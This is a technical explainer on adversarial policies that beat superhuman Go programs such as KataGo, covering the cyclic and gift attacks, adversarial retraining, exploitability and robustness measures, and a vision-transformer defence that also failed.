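# Defences against adversarial policies in game-playing AI beyond adversarial retraining, and how well they work

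## Adversarial policies in Go and the limits of retraining

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail. It may otherwise be a bad strategy that loses to ordinary players. Researchers call the player under attack the victim and the player trained to beat it the adversary.

The best-studied case comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo plays far better than any human. The natural fix is adversarial retraining, which means training the victim further on games or positions from known attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of it, and both protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained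 on but not against attackers trained afterwards. People have also tried or proposed other defences, including new network designs, deeper search and training against populations of opponents. Any of these may stop existing attackers but fail against one trained with the defence already in place.

### The rules behind the attack

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

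A group can protect itself by enclosing empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent normally cannot play inside an eye, because a stone there would have no liberties. The exception is a move that captures the group by taking its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is "dead", and strong players usually leave it on the board and play elsewhere.

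A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these experiments, each side scores the points its stones occupy plus the empty points they surround. White, who moves second, gets 6.5 extra points.

In the cyclic attack, the most important one here, the adversary places a small group that looks dead. The victim surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring, and the adversary then builds a wall around the ring. The ring now survives only if it makes two eyes, connects to friendly stones beyond the wall, or captures some adjacent enemy stones. Capturing is usually easy, because the small group inside the ring has few liberties and cannot defend itself. But KataGo tends to play elsewhere while the adversary fills the ring's liberties and eventually captures it, often taking enough stones to decide the game.

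### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network's two main outputs are the policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Both are trained through self-play, in which the program plays games against copies of itself. The policy learns to match the moves that the search favours, and the value learns to predict who won.

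The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At a position $x$ where KataGo is to move, it steps to the next position $c$ that maximises

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all positions examined so far from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move that leads to $c$, $S$ counts the positions already in the tree from a given point down, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The right-hand term favours moves to which the policy gives high probability and which the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the continuation that is worst for KataGo. When the search stops, the program usually picks the move it has explored most.

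The standard measure of search effort is visits, the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the mid-2022 network played like a weak professional without search and was stronger than any human from about 128 visits. Most of the figures below are for 512 or 4,096 visits.

The search can correct a poor judgement by looking ahead to the capture, but the network guides which lines it explores and evaluates the positions at the end of them. If the network rates a ring in danger of capture as perfectly safe, the search is unlikely to give many visits to the moves that would rescue it.

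### Training an adversary

Wang and colleagues' attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It has gray-box access to the victim, meaning it can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see the network's weights. Those weights stay fixed throughout. These are the same conditions faced by anyone who downloads KataGo, or buys a commercial program, and practises against it at home.

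The training method adapts KataGo's self-play, in which a program learns from both players' turns. The adversary instead plays against the frozen victim and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn, since the aim is to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

The adversary also needs a different search, because ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. That is sensible when the opponent is a copy of the program, but badly wrong otherwise. At the victim's turns, the adversary's search instead samples a reply from the victim network's policy. This underestimates the victim because it ignores the victim's own search. Running that search in full at each of these turns would be more accurate, but it would multiply the computation by the victim's visit count, and sampling from the policy turned out to be good enough most of the time.

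The adversary starts with random weights, and a random player loses every game to KataGo, which makes it hard to begin learning. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end, so the adversary can learn even from lost games. The adversary also trains through a curriculum of 28 stages. It first plays an early, weak KataGo network with no search, then stronger networks up to the strongest one at the time, and then that network at 2 visits, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072. It advances whenever its win rate passes a threshold, which is 50% at first and 75% later.

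In the first run of this method, the adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when it was losing under the official scoring. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, then ran the method again on the patched program and found the cyclic attack.

The cyclic adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, playing unpatched with 4,096 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later made a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to about 10%. A good part of the adversary's training went toward beating deeper search, as a checkpoint from roughly halfway through already won 94% of games against the patched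 program at 4,096 visits.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a block of four stones that looked dead, and at move 74 it started to encircle KataGo's stones around that block. KataGo could have saved those stones until move 189, with moves that a human with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games it lost, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture.

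The adversary is still a weak Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it earned only a beginner's rank after playing over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the professionals who beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues treat such a circle as the mark of a real attack. Without it, the adversary might simply be a strong Go program trained more efficiently, which would be interesting but would not show a flaw in KataGo.

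The flaw is also a general pattern that does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

### Retraining on hand-made positions

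KataGo's developer, Wu, began to repair the program in December 2022. He took positions from the adversary's games in which the trap was already under way, and added variants by hand in which the same ring had more or fewer liberties, or a different number of eyes. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these positions instead of an empty board. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found more ring shapes that fooled the program.

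This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 had lost all 400 test games against a retrained network that played with search. But that adversary had been trained before the defence existed and had not been updated since. When Wang and colleagues trained it further against the retrained networks, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it still won by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the strongest network of December 2023, which had undergone more than twice as much of this retraining. They trained two new attackers, one of which started from the earlier cyclic adversary. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits, again with a ring, but almost always with the same shape inside it. They suspect that retraining left fewer kinds of ring that worked, which forced the attacker to specialise.

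The other started from a very early checkpoint of the original adversary, before it had discovered rings, in the hope that it would explore more widely. It did, and found the gift attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it wins less often against deeper search. It is arguably the more worrying of the two results, because a larger set of hand-made ring positions might have stopped the surviving ring attacks but would not have prepared the program for a trap without a ring. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks in early 2024, but another cyclic attacker followed.

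Training the cyclic attacker took 13% as much compute as training its victim, including the compute used for the attacker's ancestors. The extra training against KataGo's newer networks took 1,098 GPU-days, or a little over 3% of the victim's training compute, which is the relevant figure for anyone who can start from an existing adversary. Wang and colleagues had earlier guessed from the slope of their training curve that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network might take about 10,000 GPU-days. The comparison is loose because the targets and win rates differ, but the December network does not seem to have become harder to attack.

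### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only what a person has thought to add. The other form of retraining that Tseng and colleagues tested is automated and trains the victim and the adversary in turn. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary levelled off, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

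During the victim's half of a round, 18% of its games were against the frozen adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. This mixture came from trial runs, in which the network got worse at normal Go with much more adversary data and was slow to learn the defence with much less. Training still weakened the final victim, which lost 66% of games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

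Each victim soon learned to beat the adversary it trained on in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games were still in its training data. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that, like an outsider's, had never played against the intermediate victims. One, the "atari" adversary, leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move. The victim could save itself by capturing any of them. In one game annotated on the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary spends over a hundred moves closing in on a large ring, then threatens to cut it at its weak links. The victim answers each threat by connecting,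 which uses up its own liberties, and at move 223 the adversary captures everything. The other attacker opens by passing several times and then sets up a fairly conventional ring.

The results below are for attacks on retrained networks, with the original attack included for comparison. All figures come from Tseng and colleagues, who took the first two from Wang and colleagues. The compute figures include training any earlier adversary that the attacker was built from.

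| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no retraining | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
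| Final victim of the nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |

The last two rows make the attackers look slightly stronger than they were. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won only 4% of its games and the stalling adversary 5%, and training had stopped making progress in both cases. Nine rounds of retraining therefore gave some protection against a new attacker with modest compute, provided the victim searches deeply. Tseng and colleagues are cautious about this result. The original adversary had also made almost no progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the ninth adversary's success shows that exploitable weaknesses existed at high visit counts.

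The procedure may not have had a fair trial. Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, while learning to defend against them took 282, about an eighteenth as much. Limited computing also meant that the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight stayed weak against a victim that searched, so some of the later defence training was practice against weak opponents. The attacks were also much alike. All nine adversaries used a ring and varied mainly its size, its place on the board and the shape of the stones inside. A human who knows the trap would recognise it in every case, but the network seems to have learned each variation separately and remained vulnerable to the next.

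The one positive sign in the results, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, is that any fixed attack was quick and easy to defend against. If somebody could efficiently produce a large and varied enough set of attacks, retraining on all of them might still remove the vulnerability, though nobody knows how many attacks that would take.

### Routes the Go experiments left open

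Any alternative defence has to improve on retraining, which stops known attacks using little compute. Retraining also increases the compute needed to find new attacks, but not enough to make them impractical. Tseng and colleagues name several alternatives that they did not test.

Some proposed defences would keep retraining but make the attacks faster to produce. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker only has to describe a situation in which the program would fail, not produce a real game in which it does. Latent adversarial training disturbs the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, in whatever direction does most harm, and trains the network to give good answers anyway. Either method could in principle replace weeks of adversary training with something much faster. Wang and colleagues' work on KataGo gives a hint of which activations to disturb.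 They compared positions with a closed ring to nearly identical ones with the ring broken, and found that the difference showed up strongly in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. It is untested whether disturbing such channels would teach the network anything about real rings.

Other proposals would replace self-play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. An exploit such as the cyclic attack might then appear during training, and the program would learn to counter it. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, changes the learning rule so that play moves towards a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy gives an adversary nothing to exploit.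 Stratego's game tree is vastly larger than Go's, which suggests that a game's size alone doesn't rule out the approach. Wang and colleagues had pointed to the same families of methods and expected population training to need more computing than self-play.

Another option is to let the victim change or respond during an attack. An online defence would keep updating the victim while an attacker is still looking for an exploit. A stateful defence records the queries it receives and looks for signs that someone is probing it. The cyclic adversary needed about a million training games, which is a lot of traffic to hide from a server's operator. A stateful defence cannot protect a program like KataGo, though, because anyone can download it and attack it in private.

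Tseng and colleagues tested only one alternative to retraining, a new architecture. Nearly all strong Go programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble with a ring of stones. They instead trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board from its first layer. A cyclic adversary trained further against this program won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 visits per move.

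## What would show that a defence works

Showing that a defence works is harder than showing that a program has a weakness, because the claim covers every opponent the program might meet, including ones nobody has trained yet. One successful attacker is enough to show a weakness, as the cyclic adversary did for the transformer.

### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure for this. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $u(\sigma,\tau)$ be the average payoff to a player who uses strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent who uses $\tau$, and let $v$ be the value of the game, which is the player's average payoff when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is

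$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau}\, u(\sigma,\tau)$$

The best response to $\sigma$ is the strategy $\tau$ that achieves the minimum. Exploitability is never negative and is zero for a Nash equilibrium strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so $v=0$. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best response is to play paper every time, which wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. The opponent gains ¼ per round on average, so the player's exploitability is ¼.

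The same payoffs work for Go. If the two players take each colour equally often, $v$ is again 0, and an adversary that wins a share $w$ of its games gains $w-(1-w)=2w-1$ per game. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of its games, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A better adversary might show that it is higher.

Finding the exact figure means finding the best possible opponent, which in the worst case requires searching the whole game tree. Poker researchers have done this for a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go has about $10^{170}$.

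Even knowing a system's exact exploitability might not help much. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. A perfect player would probably beat it nearly every time, so its exploitability would be close to 1 with or without a defence. A practical defence therefore has to make winning strategies hard to find, since removing them all is unrealistic.

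### Learning a best response

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a general method for finding strong attackers, or approximate best responses, in large games. They fix the victim's strategy, so the victim becomes part of the attacker's environment and the attacker can learn by trial and error, using a neural network and a tree search. The search takes the victim's moves from the victim's own policy, as in the attack on KataGo that Wang and colleagues developed at about the same time. In card games with hidden cards, the search also calculates how likely each hand is given the victim's actions so far, and samples hands from those probabilities.

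Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on games small enough to compute the exact best response. Against victims that moved at random, the attacker usually achieved at least 95% of the possible gain. It did about as well against rough approximations of equilibrium play in seven small games. The lower bound can be quite tight, then, but Go is too large for the same check.

Their Go victims were replicas of AlphaZero, the self-play program whose design KataGo largely follows. The replicas searched 800 positions per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that such a replica ranks between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. The two versions tested differed in how the value network learned. The attacker won about 20% of games against the standard version and 40% against the other. The second version seemed easier to exploit even though it was the stronger player,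 winning about 77% of the games between the two.

They then trained the attacker in stages, starting against a victim that searched one position per move and working up to 800. They report that its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the chart of results differently, as 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one that searched 800 positions per move. On either reading, the earlier attackers' win rates badly understated how exploitable AlphaZero was. This also weakens the comparison between the two versions, because 20% and 40% are both lower bounds, and a higher lower bound does not imply a higher true value.

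In poker, too, how much a program loses depends on the attacker. The new method won 1.259 big blinds (a big blind is a standard forced bet) per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program. An older method built specifically for poker had won between 0.522 and 4.020 big blinds per hand from the original Slumbot, depending on which bets its user allowed it to make and when.

### Three definitions of robustness

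Two players can be almost equally exploitable but differ in how hard they are to exploit. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues attacked a player that always folds and a player that roughly approximates an equilibrium. The players' exact exploitabilities are 1 and 1.01, but it was harder for the attacker to learn to beat the second.

Tseng and colleagues therefore use three definitions of robustness that are closer to what a defender can hope for.

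The first standard is human robustness. It is defined using an all-knowing observer who watches the program play and may hand some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if the observer can never find a point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. The observer chooses when to step in because the person could not be expected to predict the program's blunders. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits. For example, beginners who waste moves capturing stones that are already dead can disarm a trap by accident.

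In the cyclic attack, an amateur who took over in time would capture the weak group inside the ring and save the game. In the gift attack, an amateur would not offer the two stones. None of the defended programs that Tseng and colleagues tested meets the standard of avoiding blunders that an amateur would avoid. This standard is demanding because an attack can expose such a blunder without winning most of its games.

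The second definition, training-compute robustness, is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a victim $\pi$ and a share of games $p$, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,\text{compute to train } \pi_{\text{adv}} \;:\; \pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where the adversary $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ may use no more computing per move than the victim. Dividing by the victim's own training compute gives a relative figure. For example, an attacker that cost 13% as much to train as KataGo's December 2023 network beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The network's relative robustness at $p=0.35$ is therefore at most 13%. It could be far lower, because a cheaper attack may exist that nobody has tried.

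This measure depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker with the victim's weights can run a second copy and win half the games without any training, so the measure is only informative for attackers without the weights, or for win rates well above half.

The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. The baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim is poor at correcting its mistakes by searching more.

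The final victim of the nine retraining rounds does well by this measure against the atari adversary, which hardly ever wins at 4,096 visits. It does badly against the ninth adversary, whose win rate fell only from 59% to 42% when the victim's search was increased to sixteen times that. The same defence can therefore look robust or fragile on this measure, depending on which attacker the tester trained.

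### Fixed and fresh attackers

A fixed attack uses an attacker that existed before the defence and gets no further training. A fresh attacker trains, or trains further, against the defended program.

Fixed attacks are easy to run, but a defence can make one fail without fixing the weakness it exploits. The cyclic adversary depends on suitable replies from its victim for a hundred moves or more while the ring takes shape. If a defence changes any of those replies, the adversary can end up in positions it never learned to handle, and it is too weak a player to win from there by ordinary means. The victim may still misjudge rings as badly as before.

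A program can be vulnerable to an attack even if an existing adversary rarely beats it. Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that nobody had defended. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Yet people have beaten both programs by playing the cyclic attack by hand and adapting to each opponent as they played.

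KataGo's May 2024 network gives a cleaner comparison because Tseng and colleagues tested it against both kinds of attacker. It had trained on positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack. The fixed gift adversary had won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, but won 0 of 200 against the May network. The fixed cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

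How much do 200 games without a loss establish? If the gift adversary's true win rate were $w$, and the games were independent, the chance of it losing all 200 would be $(1-w)^{200}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$w = 1-0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

If a defended network plays 200 games against an adversary without losing, the adversary's true win rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Playing 2,000 games without a loss would lower that limit to 0.15%. The limit applies only to that adversary, playing against that network at that search setting. Playing more games against the same adversary doesn't show how well the defence works against others.

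Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the same May 2024 network, starting with a cyclic adversary from the previous year. After 293 more GPU-days of training, the new attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A fresh attacker's failure is better evidence, but it may be due to the attacker's training run rather than the defence. In the nine-round retraining experiment, the weak adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 never got beyond training against victims at 32, 16 and 16 visits, respectively. Anyone who stopped at one of those rounds might have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth adversary, which descended directly from the failed ones, later beat the same three victims even at 4,096 visits.

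Tseng and colleagues suspect that the failed adversaries got stuck refining the first trick that partly worked. They cannot rule out that the three victims these adversaries faced took more training to beat, but they doubt that any of them was more robust than the final victim.

Stopping an adversary's training slightly too early can also hide a successful attack. The team planned to end round 7 after 200 million training steps, but let it continue because the adversary's win rate began to climb noticeably faster at 190 million. The original cyclic adversary improved suddenly against deep search, reaching a 65% win rate after about 750 GPU-days. The only advance sign was that it had been losing by gradually smaller margins, which a record of wins and losses would not have shown.

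An attacker's starting point also affects how well it trains. One attacker began as a copy of the KataGo network it was meant to beat, but its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time other runs had made clear progress. In round 4, the team moved an adversary too quickly to a victim with 64 visits, and it won only 3% of games, with no sign of improvement. Training went better after the team restarted it against the same victim at 4 visits.

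Estimates of how much compute an attack needs are just as unstable. The cyclic attackers against the December 2023 and May 2024 networks started from the same adversary. The first needed 1,098 GPU-days of further training and the second only 293, even though the second faced a network with more defensive training. The second attacker also won more games against the December network at 65,536 visits, 35% compared with the first attacker's 27%. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow curriculum and an unlucky early choice of ring shape. If they had trained only the first attacker, the December network would have looked more robust than it was.

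### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that a defence works comes in several strengths, from strongest to weakest:

1. A mathematical guarantee covers all opponents at once, including those nobody has thought of. It has to apply to the program that people actually run, though. As Wang and colleagues point out, idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and KataGo, trained by a practical form of self-play, lost anyway.

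2. Failure by a fresh attacker is the best evidence available for a program as large as KataGo. It counts for more if the attacker had a large budget and the testers tried several starting points. The same attack method should also have beaten a similar program without the defence, since otherwise the method itself may be at fault.

3. Failure by a fixed attack shows that the defence stops that attack. This is worth checking first because it is cheap, and a defence that fails here needs no further testing. Passing says little about the next attacker.

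4. An analogy from another domain is a reason to try a defence. A method that protects an image classifier, or even a poker program tested against its exact best response, may not protect a Go program, where the mistakes and the ways of provoking them are different.

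## Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer

The cyclic attack works against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, which different teams built separately. Golaxy and FineArt are closed-source, but all six programs probably use a convolutional network and train through self-play. If the convolutional network causes the weakness, another kind of network should remove it. If the weakness comes from the self-play games instead, a new network trained in the same way should also misjudge rings.

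### Why a Go program might misjudge a ring

A convolutional network keeps a list of numbers for every point on the board and updates all the lists in each layer. The new list at a point depends only on the old lists at that point and the points around it. With the usual 3-by-3 neighbourhood, the update is

$$h^{(k+1)}_p = f\Big(\sum_{d} W^{(k)}_d\, h^{(k)}_{p+d}\Big)$$

where $h^{(k)}_p$ is the list at point $p$ after layer $k$, $d$ runs over the nine positions in the neighbourhood, $W^{(k)}_d$ are weights that the network learns, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Information therefore travels one point per layer and needs 18 layers to cross a 19-by-19 board. The KataGo network of June 2022 has 40 blocks of layers, so information has time to get from one side of a ring to the other. The trouble may lie in how the network combines it along the way.

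Tseng and colleagues attribute one explanation to David Wu, KataGo's developer. He proposed in 2023 that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. Liberty counting shows how that could happen. Suppose the network passes running totals along the stones of a group, so that the total going from stone $s$ to its neighbour $t$ is

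$$m_{s\to t} = l_s + \sum_{u\neq t} m_{u\to s}$$

Here $l_s$ is the number of liberties next to $s$, and $u$ runs over the other stones that touch $s$. To get the liberties of the whole group, the network adds the totals arriving at any one stone to that stone's own liberties. This works for a group that branches but never rejoins, apart from some double counting where an empty point touches two stones. In a ring, the totals keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties again. For a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, the totals have gone round twice in each direction after 40 layers, and the network counts about 20 liberties.

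A network that made this mistake would rate a ring as safe until just before its capture, as KataGo does. Wu was guessing about what the network computes. He added that a correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and would hardly improve training results if large rings almost never came up.

Another shortcut may fail in the same way. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb for spotting false eyes, which the opponent can force a player to fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, a ring of stones with two eyes that both look false. The group lives because the stones on either side of each eye also connect around the rest of the ring.

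In the same interview, Wu attributes much of the problem to the training data. Large rings are so rare in self-play that the network never fits them well, and it extrapolates from ordinary groups instead. Adding examples helps only up to a point because the number of possible cases grows very quickly. The right move can depend on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large the eyes are, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. Self-play covers many of these combinations for ordinary groups, but what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings, whereas people usually understand the idea after a few examples.

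Self-play may also keep rings rare. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program has little incentive to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions in the same way. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither will play a hundred moves to try to capture it, so no game will correct the evaluation.

These explanations are compatible, and Wu's original proposal combined them. The failures of retraining fit both, because a network would have to memorise one shape after another if it could not represent rings in general, and might do the same if it had seen too few of them. Telling the two explanations apart requires training a different kind of network on the same kind of games.

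### How a transformer moves information

A transformer's main operation is attention, which lets every part of the board draw directly on every other part. In its simplest form, the update is

$$h'_p=\sum_q a_{pq}\,V h_q, \qquad a_{pq}=\frac{\exp\big(Qh_p\cdot Kh_q/\sqrt{n}\big)}{\sum_r \exp\big(Qh_p\cdot Kh_r/\sqrt{n}\big)}$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that the network learns and $n$ is the length of the lists $Qh_p$ and $Kh_q$. The weight $a_{pq}$ sets how much part $p$ takes from part $q$. It depends on what the two parts contain and not on a fixed neighbourhood, so a stone can take information from the far side of its own ring in a single layer. Nothing guarantees that training will find this use for attention, but the network no longer has to relay everything from neighbour to neighbour.

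KataGo differs less from a transformer than it may seem, because its network can also gather information from the whole board within one layer. According to Go Magic, this was one of Wu's early improvements to the AlphaZero design and made the network much stronger. It helps the network judge who is ahead, or whether there is a relevant fight in the opposite corner. But a summary of the whole board does not show how the stones connect, which is what matters for a ring.

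Members of Tseng's team had earlier tried a smaller change, training convolutional networks with wider neighbourhoods. These networks judged rings no better. But they had learned from KataGo's old self-play games, in which rings were rare and both players misjudged them, so the result could not distinguish between the two explanations. The team generated new games from scratch to train the transformer.

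### A transformer trained through self-play

The transformer takes the same inputs as KataGo: 22 yes-or-no features for each point, such as whether it holds a stone and of which colour, and 19 numbers that describe the whole game, including the rules in force and which recent moves were passes. The network adds a row and a column of padding to a full-size board, then divides it into 100 patches of two by two points. Sixteen layers, each with six parallel attention operations, process the patches. KataGo's usual output layers then produce the policy, the value and the other predictions. The network has 29 million weights, slightly more than the 26 million in KataGo's December 2023 network.

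Tseng and colleagues started with a four-layer network because small networks generate games quickly, then moved to eight layers and finally 16. Each larger network first trained on games generated by the previous one, then on games against itself. The whole run took 1,247 GPU-days, but they estimate it would have taken 563 if they had not used unnecessarily slow arithmetic.

At 32,768 visits per move, the finished program had an estimated rating of 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877). At 65,536 visits the estimate was 3,974. A version running at that setting played 1,000 ranked games on a public server and rose to ninth place. It also won two of three games against professionals.

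The program lost the other professional game after misplaying the "flying dagger", a difficult opening sequence in the corner. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and its developer fixed it by starting some self-play games from positions in that sequence. The transformer's training included no hand-picked positions. So both a convolutional network and a transformer failed to learn the same rare pattern from ordinary self-play, which slightly supports the data explanation.

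The transformer needs a lot of search to reach this level. KataGo's December 2023 network has a similar estimated rating, 3,951, at 64 visits, about a thousandth as many as the transformer uses. KataGo's training also used far more compute, so Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network as a control. It had ten blocks, used self-play settings similar to the transformer's and took 121 GPU-days to train. It learned faster than the four-layer transformer and ended up slightly stronger than the eight-layer one, which had five times as many weights.

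### Attacking the transformer

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The adversary loses to novices, so it could not have won those games by ordinary play. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, shows four of the wins, with margins of 86.5 to 130.5 points, which are consistent with the capture of a very large group.

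The team then trained the adversary further against the transformer, increasing the transformer's search from one visit per move to 2,048. This took 409 GPU-days. Using only 600 visits per move, the new adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum the transformer had used during the adversary's training.

In one of these games, the attacker claims the centre at move 17 and has a group there by move 49. The transformer gradually surrounds that group, completing a ring at move 248. Seven moves later, the transformer captures the group inside. This would normally save the ring, but the attacker plays back into the empty space and builds another group there. By move 283 the ring can no longer be saved, and the attacker captures it at move 335. The attacker usually wins like this, with its own stones low along the edges and the transformer holding a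 huge, crowded centre.

The team's Go expert, playing without computer help, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, using a shape from some of the original adversary's wins. This was the easiest of the attacks on defended programs that the expert reproduced by hand.

Comparing the attacker's training compute with the victim's can exaggerate the transformer's robustness. Counting its ancestors, the attacker took 467% as much compute to train as the transformer, compared with 13% or less for attackers against KataGo's retrained networks. But the transformer took very little compute to train, and most of the attacker's compute went into the original adversary, which already existed. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. In GPU-days, that is between the amounts of further training for the cyclic attackers against KataGo's May 2024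 and December 2023 networks.

To check whether the new attacker had found a flaw peculiar to transformers, Tseng and colleagues ran it against the convolutional control network, which it had never played. That network was also highly vulnerable, even though the two networks had different architectures and had learned from separate sets of games.

The team also tested earlier checkpoints of both networks. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as it improved. Its vulnerability dropped briefly at each switch to a larger network, because the new network started with random weights, but returned while that network was still training on its predecessor's games. The control network followed the same pattern, but became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength. Tseng and colleagues take this difference as a hint that transformers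 may be marginally more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength, which is the strongest support their experiment gives for the architecture as a defence.

### Was the network too shallow or too briefly trained?

Sixteen layers may not be enough for the whole-board analysis that a ring requires. Attention can connect distant stones in one step, but detecting that a long chain closes on itself may still take several, and the network also has to evaluate liberties and eyes.

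Tseng and colleagues argue that lack of depth was not the problem, because the attacker still often beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards at 512 visits. A transformer that lacked depth should do better on smaller boards, where it has less to process. The original adversary had similarly beaten the undefended KataGo on boards as small as 12 by 12.

They also built a ring by hand on an 11-by-11 board, in a position that Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. So the closed ring caused the error, since the transformer judged a nearly identical position on the same board correctly. At 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly, putting White's chance at 6.5%.

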